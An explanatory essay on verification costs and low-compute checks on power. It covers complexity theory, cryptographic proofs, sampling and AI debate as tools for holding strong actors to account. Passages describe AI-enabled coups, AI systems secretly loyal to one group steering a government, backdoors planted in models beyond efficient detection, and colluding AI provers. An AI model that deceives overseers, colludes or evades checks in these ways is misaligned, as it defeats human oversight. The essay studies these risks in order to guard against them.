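# Is checking cheaper than doing? Verification costs and low-compute checks on power

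## Acting, finding evidence and checking it: three costs to compare

For many problems, checking a proposed answer takes far less work than finding one. This is a basic observation of computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. It also offers a political hope. Citizens, newspapers, courts and small states cannot buy as much computation as a large government or a leading AI company, but if checking is easier than doing, they need only enough to check what the stronger party says and does. Proposals to oversee strong AI systems by having two of them debate before a weaker judge start from the same idea.

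Compute, the amount of computation a party can pay for to train or run AI models, is already very unequally distributed. This inequality matters most for an AI-enabled power grab, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human cooperation. Coups have so far needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or talk. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems could do that work instead, and that overseers could find it very hard to detect a system's secret loyalty to one person if its developer is well ahead of them technologically. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Extreme power concentration* adds that today's checks and balances suit a world in which capabilities are much more even. It describes a fictional company whose AI systems quietly steer a government in the early 2030s, leaving technical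 traces too subtle for weaker models to detect. The overseers in this scenario fail to notice the evidence, so they never get to weigh it.

### Factoring a 270-digit number

The hope looks most convincing for factoring. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very laborious with every known method for ordinary computers. The RSA encryption scheme depends on that difficulty, and the company RSA Security once offered cash prizes to anyone who could factor the products on a published list. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, factored the entry called RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors.

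*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, and that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one GPU working for a year). The anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken?* gives the same total and adds that up to 2,048 GPUs worked at once. Both cite Weis's own write-up, so they are not independent estimates. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. Using them lowered the bill but not the amount of computation. The 2020 record, an 829-bit number, took roughly 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of ordinary machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website.

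Confirming the result takes one multiplication. A laptop can split each factor into seven 64-bit pieces, make 49 small multiplications and add up the results in less than a millionth of a second. The roughly 950 million seconds of GPU time is around 10¹⁵ times as long, and the gap is larger if one allows for the GPU being the faster machine. Part of the check can be done by hand. The two factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A wrong pair could pass this test by luck, but not the full multiplication.

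Nobody has to trust the person who did the searching, either. Earlier the same month Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260", which is a slightly smaller number on the list. He explained almost nothing about his method, apart from a remark about pencil and paper that was probably a joke. But as *Scientific American*'s "Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?" points out, a reader could check the claim by dividing RSA-260 by the number he posted.

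### Actor, finder and checker

To apply this to the conduct of the powerful, we need to separate three roles. The *actor* is the powerful party under scrutiny. The *finder* searches for evidence of an abuse and puts it in a form that others can check. The *checker*, which complexity theorists call the verifier, decides whether evidence already in hand supports a claim. One person can fill two roles, as when a journalist finds a document and authenticates it, but the costs remain separate. *Search cost* is the computation, time and access needed to find the evidence. *Checking cost* is the computation and time needed to test the evidence once it is found. A *certificate* is evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly, without repeating the search. Weis's two factors are a certificate for the claim that RSA-896 is a product of two smaller numbers.

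In the factoring example, Weis is the finder, and anyone who multiplies his factors together is a checker. The gap of 10¹⁵ is between the finder's work and the checker's. "Checking is easier than doing" is therefore a misleading slogan for what factoring demonstrates, because "doing" here means the finder's work, not the actor's.

Factoring also has a counterpart to the actor, namely whoever made RSA-896 by picking two primes and multiplying them. A laptop can do that in moments. Checking the factors also takes little compute, so nearly all the compute had to come from whoever wanted to find them. This makes RSA useful for keeping secrets, but it is a much less encouraging model for exposing them, because somebody who abuses power is in the position of the number's maker. The actor spends compute on the abuse, gets whatever the abuse brings, and has no reason to hand anyone the proof, whereas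 Weis and Lu had every reason to publish.

The point can be put as an inequality. Let *S* be the search cost, *C* the checking cost and *B* the budget of everyone willing to work on exposing the abuse. Leaving aside luck and volunteers from inside, exposure requires

*S* + *C* ≤ *B*.

Making evidence easier to check lowers *C* but does not change *S*. If *S* alone exceeds *B*, the abuse stays hidden no matter how easy the evidence would be to check. The resources the actor uses do not determine *S* either. A vast operation may be easy to notice because it has buildings to photograph and contractors to question, while a ruinous decision may take one sentence to write and leave a single trace.

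### One file among ten million

Suppose that an official secretly orders the surveillance of a political opponent. The order is one file in a government archive of ten million. (The case and all its figures are invented.)

The official can write the order in a few minutes. The surveillance takes more work, since AI systems have to transcribe the opponent's calls and read the messages, but none of that work produces anything the public can look at.

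The finder first needs access to the archive, and no amount of compute can substitute for it. If a court grants access, a person who takes one minute to skim and dismiss each file would need about 83 years of full-time work to get through all ten million, and on average half that to reach the order. An AI model that costs a tenth of a cent per file could read everything for $10,000, which a newspaper can afford. But the model will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand, the finder receives some 10,000 false alarms. Each takes a person only ten minutes to check, but together they take about ten months. And if the model is too weak to recognise an order phrased as routine maintenance of a telephone contract, it will not flag the right file at all.

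The actor can also make the search take more work, and this is where an advantage in compute does its damage. An official with plenty of compute can have a model write another ten million dull memoranda, which doubles the reading, or can split the order into several instructions that each look innocent. Padding alone doesn't change how long it takes to check the real order once it is found.

Once the checker has the file, reading it takes minutes. Confirming that the signature is the official's, that the archive's register lists the file under the right date and that no judge approved the surveillance might take a few days. This takes longer than checking two factors of RSA-896, and it is also a different kind of check. Multiplying the factors is enough to prove them correct, but anyone can forge a memorandum, so a document is a good certificate only together with whatever ties it to its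 author. Even so, a court with almost no computers could do this work, and if a clerk leaked the file number, the court could find the file quickly.

### Claims that something happened and claims that nothing did

So far the claim to be checked has been that the official gave such an order. This is an *existence claim*, a claim that something happened at least once, and one instance proves it. For example, someone who says "There is a misprint in this book" can give a page and line for the listener to check. An *absence claim* is a claim that something never happened, such as "There is no misprint in this book." No single line can prove this, so the listener has to read the whole book to check it.

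For the archive, the absence claim is that the official never ordered any surveillance of the opponent. Checking it means going through all ten million files and then asking whether the archive is complete, because the official may have given the order by telephone or deleted it afterwards. Reading a random sample is a good way to detect repeated orders, but it is likely to miss a single order, even a decisive one. If one file in a thousand were an unlawful order, a sample of 3,000 files would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the whole archive contained only one such order, the chance would be 0.03%.

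A single instance that proves the existence claim also refutes the absence claim. One document can refute a government that says "we have never done this", but an innocent government has no simple way to clear itself, because no document can show that something never happened. Critics therefore have an advantage only once they have evidence.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a paper on theoretical attacks against newer encryption methods. A rumour spread that the paper had broken RSA, but it had not, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. The site *Is RSA broken?* changes its answer to "yes" only if somebody produces correct prime factors of an unsolved 2,048-bit number, the size in common use, or if recognised cryptographers confirm a break. That is a sound test for an existence claim. The site's "no"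 is weaker, because it can only mean that nobody has come forward, and a spy agency able to factor such numbers would keep quiet and read other people's messages.

### P and NP in plain words

Complexity theory counts a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial".) Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker who can work out the answer quickly doesn't need the certificate.

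A school timetable shows the difference. A school wants to know whether it can fit its 50 exams into ten time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. A timetable that works is a certificate for "yes", and checking it means looking at no more than 1,225 pairs of exams to see whether two in the same slot share a pupil. Trying every possible timetable means going through 10⁵⁰ of them. One more exam adds 50 pairs to the check and multiplies the possible timetables by ten. There are better methods than trying every timetable, but nobody knows one that is fast on every case of this problem, however many exams and slots there are. The definition of NP doesn't require a short certificate for "no", so if no timetable works, the school may have no short way of showing this, which is the same difficulty as with other claims of absence.

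Factoring shows the same kind of growth. According to the extrapolation on *Is RSA broken?*, a 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much searching as RSA-896, though the site presents this as an order of magnitude, not a forecast. Multiplying the factors to confirm them would take about five times as long. The P versus NP problem is whether such gaps are avoidable, that is, whether a computer can always answer a question quickly if it can check certificates for it quickly. Most computer scientists expect that the answer is no, but Eisele notes that the problem was still open in December 2026.

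Searching the ten million files for such an order, by contrast, is a problem in P. It is easy by the theory's standards, since reading every file once is enough and doubling the number of files only doubles the time. The finder can't do it because the archive is too big, the order is too well disguised or the finder has no access to the files, and a proof that P equals NP would not help because the problem is already in P.

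## What complexity theory proves about checking and finding

A proof that P equals NP would not help anyone search the archive, and a proof that the two classes differ would do little for people trying to hold the official to account. The conjecture that they differ means only that some questions are hard to answer even though their "yes" answers are easy to check. Using it to argue that checking is easier than doing in general is circular, because NP is defined to include only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Questions outside NP may have no easy check.

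### The program that halts

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, illustrated this objection with a task that is easier to do than to check, which is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running for ever. Anyone can write one, since the program can just print one word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method exists for checking whether a program halts. If some program could always determine this, a programmer could write a second program that applies the first to its own text and then makes the answer wrong, by stopping if the answer is "runs for ever" and running for ever if the answer is "halts".

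Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the person who sets the task doesn't have to judge every possible program. Given a program that searches all possible proofs in arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction, they can reject it and ask for a clearer one. Christiano compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

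The halting example also leaves out the certificate. Someone who writes a program that stops after 40 steps can give the checker that number, and the checker can run the program for 40 steps. For any fixed yes-or-no question, checking need never be harder than answering, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer alone. Checking is harder than doing in Wentworth's example only because the example compares two different tasks, writing one convenient program and judging an arbitrary one.

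Wentworth answered that he worried less about borderline cases than about adversaries. A checker's method has to work on any program it is given, and an adversary will look for one that fools it. The checker would then accept the bad program instead of sending it back. He argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If a missed error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that with such a penalty nobody would write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough for delegating work to AI systems.

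Christiano granted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to cover everything. But he said that flaws are also easier to check than to find. It is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security hole, and usually quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. He asked for an example of a flaw that remains hard to confirm after somebody has pointed it out. Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, and took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a correct refutation. That is weak evidence, since juries can go wrong for many other reasons. Christiano replied that one can measure how long a confirmation takes, and that a person who reports a software hole can prove it exists by exploiting it. He had looked at some entries to a contest for innocent-looking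 malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them.

Wentworth is still right that no theorem makes checking easier than doing in general. Christiano's first reply works wherever the checker can refuse what is offered, as a customer, a licensing authority or a judge considering a warrant application can. But a citizen who can't tell whether the government has ordered surveillance can't reject it and demand something easier to check. Christiano's second reply applies better to the conduct of the powerful, because a correct accusation can usually be confirmed. However, it assumes someone has already found the flaw, and a checker can confirm one reported flaw after another without ever knowing that none is left.

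Wentworth (2024) returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, and in the discussion that followed he maintained that most real-world problems lie outside NP. For example, he could not write down a test that only the best fridge by his own long-term values would pass, so he could not check somebody else's proof that a fridge was the best. A commenter objected that this is not a computational problem at all, because nobody can specify what would count as a solution, even with unlimited computing time. Another pointed out that "checking is easier than doing" is a different claim from "checking is easy". A buyer may overlook many faults in a fridge but would still have far more trouble building a better one.

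The objection about specification matters for charges against an official. There is a definite test for whether a judge signed an order, but none for whether the surveillance was a disproportionate use of power, and compute will not give either side one. Complexity theory becomes relevant only after a legislature or a court has reduced the charge to facts that somebody could prove.

### NP and coNP, or accusing and clearing

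Wentworth considers it hard to verify whether an AI system engages in strategic deception. The claim that it does not is an absence claim, and complexity theory has a separate class for questions of this type. *coNP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The reverse of the school's question about its exams is "Does every timetable contain a clash?", which is in coNP because one timetable without clashes proves that the answer is no.

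Absence claims of this kind are not known to have short certificates in general, and most theorists expect that many have none. The standard test case is *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a formula's true-or-false variables can be set to make the formula true. Any problem in NP can be translated into this form. A setting that works is a certificate for "yes", but *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) says that short certificates for "no" are unlikely to exist in the worst case. Nobody has proved that they don't. A proof would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which is the more famous question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the separation of such classes among the field's important open problems.

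Some absence claims have short certificates because a mathematical structure rules out all the alternatives at once. One is that RSA-896 has no factor of fewer than 100 digits, apart from 1. Weis published two 135-digit factors of it, and a computer can quickly confirm that both are prime. A number can be split into primes in only one way, so RSA-896 has no smaller factors except 1. Another is that no routing can get more than 40 lorries an hour from a depot to a port. To prove this, it is enough to identify a set of roads that together can carry only 40 lorries an hour and show that every route must use at least one of them.

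A pile of unrelated files has no such structure. A checker working alone has to read all ten million to clear the official, because the order could be in any unread file. This doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

Checking that no solution exists can take far more computing time than checking a solution. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives a measured example from mathematics. The problem is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5) is all one colour. A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second. Once 7,825 is included, no valid colouring exists. Finding a proof of this took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores.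 The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 hours of processor time.

Part of the reason is short. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 completes a triple whichever colour it gets. But the claim about every valid colouring is itself an absence claim, that no valid colouring is an exception, and nobody knows a short proof of it. Heule and colleagues left open whether a proof that a person could read exists.

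They checked the proof with a program that might itself have contained mistakes, so Cruz-Filipe and colleagues repeated the exercise with a checker they had formally proved correct. Rebuilding the proof took 508 days of processor time, and converting it to a suitable format took 871 more. Checking it took 2,608 days, which was about five times as long as rebuilding it and more processor time than the original search had used. Much of that time was due to using a formally proved checker. On a set of 280 competition problems, an ordinary version of the checker finished in 14 minutes, while the proved version took almost five days for the 260 it completed within the time limit.

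An innocent official, too, usually has no short proof to offer, so failing to prove innocence is poor evidence of guilt. The legal rule that the accuser carries the burden of proof fits this well, because the accuser may be able to meet it with little work. The rule also protects a guilty official who hid the order well.

The law can turn some claims of innocence into existence claims. If it requires a warrant for each surveillance order, an official can show that a judge approved an order by producing the warrant, which is easier than proving that nothing about the order was unlawful. A checker can then go through 200 orders and ask for 200 warrants. The claim that there were no other orders is still an absence claim.

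### Freivalds' test

The checks so far follow a fixed procedure and have no chance of error. A checker who makes random choices and tolerates a small chance of error can sometimes do much less work. In 1979, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published an example, a test for whether someone has multiplied two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) correctly.

Suppose that someone hands over three 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, *A*, *B* and *C*, and claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes 10,000 multiplications for each of its 100 million entries, or 10¹² in all. The checker instead picks a random column *r* of 10,000 zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Computing *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), then *Cr* takes 10⁸ multiplications per step, so one trial takes 3 × 10⁸, about 3,300 times fewer than the schoolbook method.

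The two columns always agree if the claim is true, and agree with probability at most one half if it is false. The University of Washington's *lecture 13* gives a short proof. Let *D* be the difference *AB* − *C*. If the claim is false, *D* has a nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test can pass only if *Dr* is zero in row *i*. That entry of *Dr* equals *d* times the *j*-th digit of *r*, plus terms that don't depend on that digit. Whatever the other digits are, switching the *j*-th digit from 0 to 1 changes the entry by *d*, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero.

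For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the claimed product *C* has 51 as its last entry. With *r* = (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), so the test misses the error. With *r* = (1, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) but *Cr* is (41, 94). The test catches the error whenever the second entry of *r* is 1, which is half the time.

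Each trial with a new random column at least halves the chance of missing an error. After twenty trials, that chance is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the checker has made 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, about 170 times fewer than the schoolbook method. According to *Randomness in Computing* (Raskhodnikova, 2022), the fastest known way to check the product without randomness is to compute it again.

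The test is effective because every entry of *C* can affect the comparison. With the computation needed for one trial, a checker could instead recompute 30,000 of the 100 million entries. If exactly one entry were wrong, that spot check would have a 0.03% chance of finding it, compared with 50% for one trial of Freivalds' test.

Whoever computed *C* has to hand it over but need not cooperate any further. The checker must also have *A* and *B*, and must keep *r* secret until *C* is fixed, since a cheat who knew *r* could choose a wrong *C* that still passes the test. The test confirms only arithmetic. Running a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so a checker with the right data could confirm the calculations by which a model transcribed an opponent's phone calls, but not who ordered the transcription or whether a judge had approved it.

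### Interactive proofs

Matrix multiplication has an algebraic structure that makes its results easy to check. For many other claims, a weak checker needs help from the party making the claim, which complexity theorists call the *prover*. The prover may have far more compute than the checker, and may lie.

In an *interactive proof*, the checker asks the prover a series of partly random questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no prover, however powerful, may be able to convince the checker of a false one except with very small probability. The questions have to be random, as Kalai (2018) explains in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, because a prover who could predict them could write out the whole conversation in advance. The interactive proof would then be no more powerful than an ordinary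 certificate.

Interaction seems to be much more powerful when the verifier can ask random questions. In the early 1990s, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir showed that interactive proofs exist for exactly those questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class of questions is called *PSPACE*, and the theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. (The same class appears in the theory of debate between AI systems.) PSPACE contains coNP, so absence claims with no known short certificate still have interactive proofs, provided that a prover takes part.

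The main tool is the *sum-check protocol*, which Goldreich (2017) describes in detail in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*. For example, the claim to check might be that no setting of 100 true-or-false variables satisfies a certain formula. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not *x*" with 1 − *x* and "and" with multiplication, the formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 for every setting that satisfies it and 0 for every other setting. The sum of the polynomial's values over all 2¹⁰⁰ settings is the number of settings that satisfy the formula, so the claim is true exactly when this sum is zero.

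An example with two variables shows how the checker tests such a claim. The polynomial *xy* equals 1 when both variables are 1, and 0 for the other three combinations of 0 and 1, so the true sum is 1. A lying prover claims the sum is 0. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so there are only 101 numbers.

1. The checker asks for the sum over *y* alone, as a function of *x*. The honest answer is the function *x*. But its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would contradict the prover's claim, so the prover has to send a different straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0.
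2. The checker picks a random number for *x*. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so with a probability of at least 100/101 the prover's line gives a false value there, and the prover now has to defend that value.
3. The checker does the same with *y*. This leaves a claim about the value of *xy* at one random point, which the checker can work out alone.

The prover's lie succeeds with probability at most 2/101. For 100 variables, the protocol takes 100 rounds. If the formula has 300 short conditions and the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the chance that a lie succeeds is less than one in 10²⁵ by Goldreich's general bound. The checker could do its part on a laptop, but the honest prover has to add up about 10³⁰ terms, which would take the largest existing supercomputers many thousands of years.

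So in principle, a government with unlimited compute could clear itself of a charge before a court that has only a laptop, even if no short document could refute the charge. But the guarantee only protects the court against false proofs. It doesn't oblige the government to answer the court's questions, and if the government declines, the court learns only that it declined.

Kalai also describes proofs with two provers who cannot communicate. The checker questions them separately and compares their answers, as detectives do with suspects in different rooms. These proofs cover an even larger class of problems, because it is hard for two liars to stay consistent without talking to each other. The difficulty is keeping the provers apart. If both are AI systems that belong to the same actor, the checker has to rely on that actor to prevent them from communicating.

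### Proofs that can be checked by reading three bits

An interactive proof requires the prover to be present, whereas a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a written document that the checker tests by reading a few random places. By the *PCP theorem*, a prover can rewrite an ordinary proof, with only a polynomial increase in length, so that the checker needs to read just three bits. If the claim is false, the checker detects this with some fixed probability. If that probability is one half, repeating the test twenty times, which means reading 60 bits, leaves about a one in a million chance of accepting a false claim.

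The rewriting spreads any error over a large part of the document, so a spot check is likely to find it. In an ordinary proof, a spot check would almost certainly miss a single false line among a million, even though that line invalidates the proof.

In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg quote a promise from a 1991 paper, part of the work that led up to the theorem, that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". This is almost literally the political hope. However, the checker must know the program, its input (or at least a fingerprint of the input) and the claimed output. A citizen who doesn't know which program a ministry runs, or on what data, has no claim to check. The prover must also write the proof in the special format, which was infeasible for a long time. According to Walfish and Blumberg, using the theorem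 directly would have taken thousands of years and more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe.

The prover also has to fix the whole proof before learning which places the checker will read, because otherwise it could make up suitable answers as the questions came in. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed that the prover can keep the long document and hand over only a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that lets the checker detect any later change to the document. This saves the checker from storing the proof, but it weakens the guarantee. As Kalai explains, the proof is now convincing only if the prover cannot break the cryptography behind the fingerprint, whereas an interactive proof holds against any prover. The difference could matter if the prover has far more compute than anyone else and perhaps secret methods of attack.

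### Proofs that an ordinary computer can supply

The honest prover in the IP = PSPACE theorem has to do far too much work for practical use. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum 2017; first appeared in 2008) studies a more modest situation, in which a client has a calculation done on someone else's server and wants to know that the result is right. In a *doubly efficient* proof, the honest prover's work is at most polynomial in the work of the calculation itself, and the checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

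MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) introduces the protocol by first describing a simpler method that doesn't work well. The calculation is represented as layers of gates, each of which adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The prover claims a certain output. The checker asks for the two values that went into the last gate, confirms that they give that output, then picks one at random and repeats the process for the gate it came from. If the claimed output is false, at least one of the two values must also be false. A checker who picks a false value every time will eventually reach a false claim about the input, and will detect it because the checker knows the input. With 20 layers, however, the chance of picking a false value every time may be as low as one in a million.

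Goldwasser and colleagues fixed this by encoding each layer as a polynomial and using the sum-check protocol to test claims about a whole layer at once. A false claim about one layer then almost certainly leads to a false claim about the next, so the checker no longer has to guess. For a network of about a million gates in 20 layers, the prover sends a few hundred numbers, or a few kilobytes.

Some absence claims have proofs of this kind. Goldreich describes one for the claim that a network contains no group of a given size whose members are all linked to each other. Among 10,000 telephone accounts there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible groups of five. To verify that there is no group of five in which everyone has called everyone else, the checker does work roughly proportional to the size of the call records, which cover 50 million pairs of accounts. The prover evaluates a sum with 10²⁰ terms,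 which is still a lot of computing but 10 billion times less than in the example with 100 variables.

Doubly efficient proofs don't exist for every calculation. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues works for calculations that many machines can carry out in parallel, and Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum later found one for calculations that need little memory. Kalai expects that no interactive proof with a fast checker covers calculations whose memory needs grow in step with their running time. If the checker relies on cryptography, methods exist for all of these calculations, and by 2018 at least one widely used cryptocurrency depended on such proofs. Producing a proof takes more work than running the program. In the early systems that Walfish and Blumberg surveyed, even the best provers, which handled only certain kinds of calculation, needed 10 to 100 times as much work.

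Suppose the ministry that holds the archive runs a program to flag unlawful surveillance orders and reports that the program flagged none. With a doubly efficient proof, a court could confirm with little computation that this program gave this result on this archive. The ministry would have to run the prover's side of the protocol, and the court would need a fingerprint of the archive. The program would also have to recognise an order phrased as maintenance of a telephone contract. If it can't, or if the official never filed the order, the court will receive a valid proof and still not learn of the order. A ministry with something to hide has no reason to volunteer any of this, but a parliament could make it a condition of the ministry's budget. Christiano's reply to Wentworth would then apply, because the parliament could refuse to pay until it receives a proof it can check.

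### How many records a finder has to read

A finder who gets no help from the actor can't use any of these proofs. The simplest alternative is to read records at random. Let *p* be the share of records that are false, and assume for now that the finder recognises a false record on reading it. One random draw misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, *k* of them all miss with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

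1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If 1% of the records are false, about 300 random draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. In general, reaching that chance takes about 3/*p* draws, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false. This number does not depend on the size of the archive, so 300 draws work as well for ten million records as for a hundred thousand.

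Sampling takes many draws when false records are rare. If one in a million is false, 3/*p* is three million draws. In an archive of a million records with a single false one, the finder can do better by never reading the same record twice. The chance of having found the false record after *k* records is then *k* divided by a million, so a 95% chance takes 950,000 records, nearly the whole archive.

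Walfish and Blumberg likewise note that checking a server's answers by sampling works only if wrong answers are fairly frequent. Election audits can often use small samples because they look for errors numerous enough to change the result. An actor who abuses power, however, can usually choose how many traces to leave. Random sampling at least keeps the actor from gaining by choosing where to leave them, since every record is equally likely to be checked.

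Repeated abuses are much riskier for the actor. If an inspector reads a random 1% of all surveillance orders, an official who gives one unlawful order has a 99% chance of escaping notice. After 300 unlawful orders, the chance that the inspector has read none of them is about 5%. The formula is the same, with the inspection rate as *p* and the number of abuses as *k*.

All these figures assume that the finder recognises every false record in the sample. If the finder, or the finder's AI model, recognises only one in ten, the effective share of false records falls to a tenth of *p* and the sample has to be ten times as large, such as 3,000 records instead of 300. If the recognition rate is practically zero, no sample is large enough. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant behaviour in an AI model that no efficient test will detect.

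## Debate between AI systems before a weak judge: the theory

Someone who checks a random sample of records will probably miss a single false one. The search would be much easier with help from someone who had studied all the records and wanted to expose the false one. *Debate*, a method for overseeing AI systems, is meant to provide that help. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a *judge*, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. Ideally, the judge only has to examine the point on which the two systems disagree.

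### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems for tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
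5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and training rewards each debater for winning.

After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which the judge may prefer because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. A complete case for either place would cover the beaches, the climate and every other destination, but the debate follows a single line of argument. If both debaters are strong, the outcome of that line is evidence of how strong the complete case is.

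The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### Why optimal debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time to see what debate could achieve in principle. Without debaters, the program can answer only questions in P. If one debater may give it a certificate, it can also answer questions in NP. Adding an opponent lets it answer still more questions. Suppose Alice presents a delivery route and claims that no route is shorter. She may have no short proof of that, but Bob can refute her by showing a shorter route. If Bob is capable and has none to show, the judge can believe her.

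Each further move adds a layer of claim and reply. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play before this judge gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the same class of questions that interactive proofs can answer.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15, and at least one of these figures must be false. She says four and three. Bob knows there are only two primes from 8 to 15, so he points to that range. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to 12 to 15. She claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob points to the last pair, and Alice has to say which number is prime. If she says 15, the judge finds that it is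 3 × 5, and she loses.

For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes about 100 rounds. The judge does about 100 additions and tests one number. But Bob has to know the true counts to point to the right half, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) steps for the full count.

Alice and Bob can debate any long calculation in the same way. A program with limited memory may run for an exponentially long time. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out.

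Interactive proofs need random questions to reach PSPACE, whereas the judge of a debate makes no random choices because Bob decides where to look. But the theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which may require knowing the halfway state of a computation that no real computer could finish. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect practical AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

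### Cross-examination: 43 bits for a trillion steps

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a lot. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how much by a question's *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict against any dishonest debater. The debate itself can be any length.

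They keep the number small by *cross-examination*. The computation in dispute is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, including the final answer.
2. Bob either accepts the list or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads that number, looks up the gate's output and its two inputs in Alice's list, and checks whether they fit.

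If Alice's final answer is false, her list has at least one wrong gate for Bob to point to, because if every gate were correct, the answer would be too. If her list is correct, any gate he names will pass the check.

In a network of *s* gates, it takes log₂ *s* bits to write the number of a gate. The output and the two inputs are three more bits, so the judge reads at most

log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

For a computation of 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) steps, the judge therefore has to read 43 bits, about as much as five letters of ordinary text.

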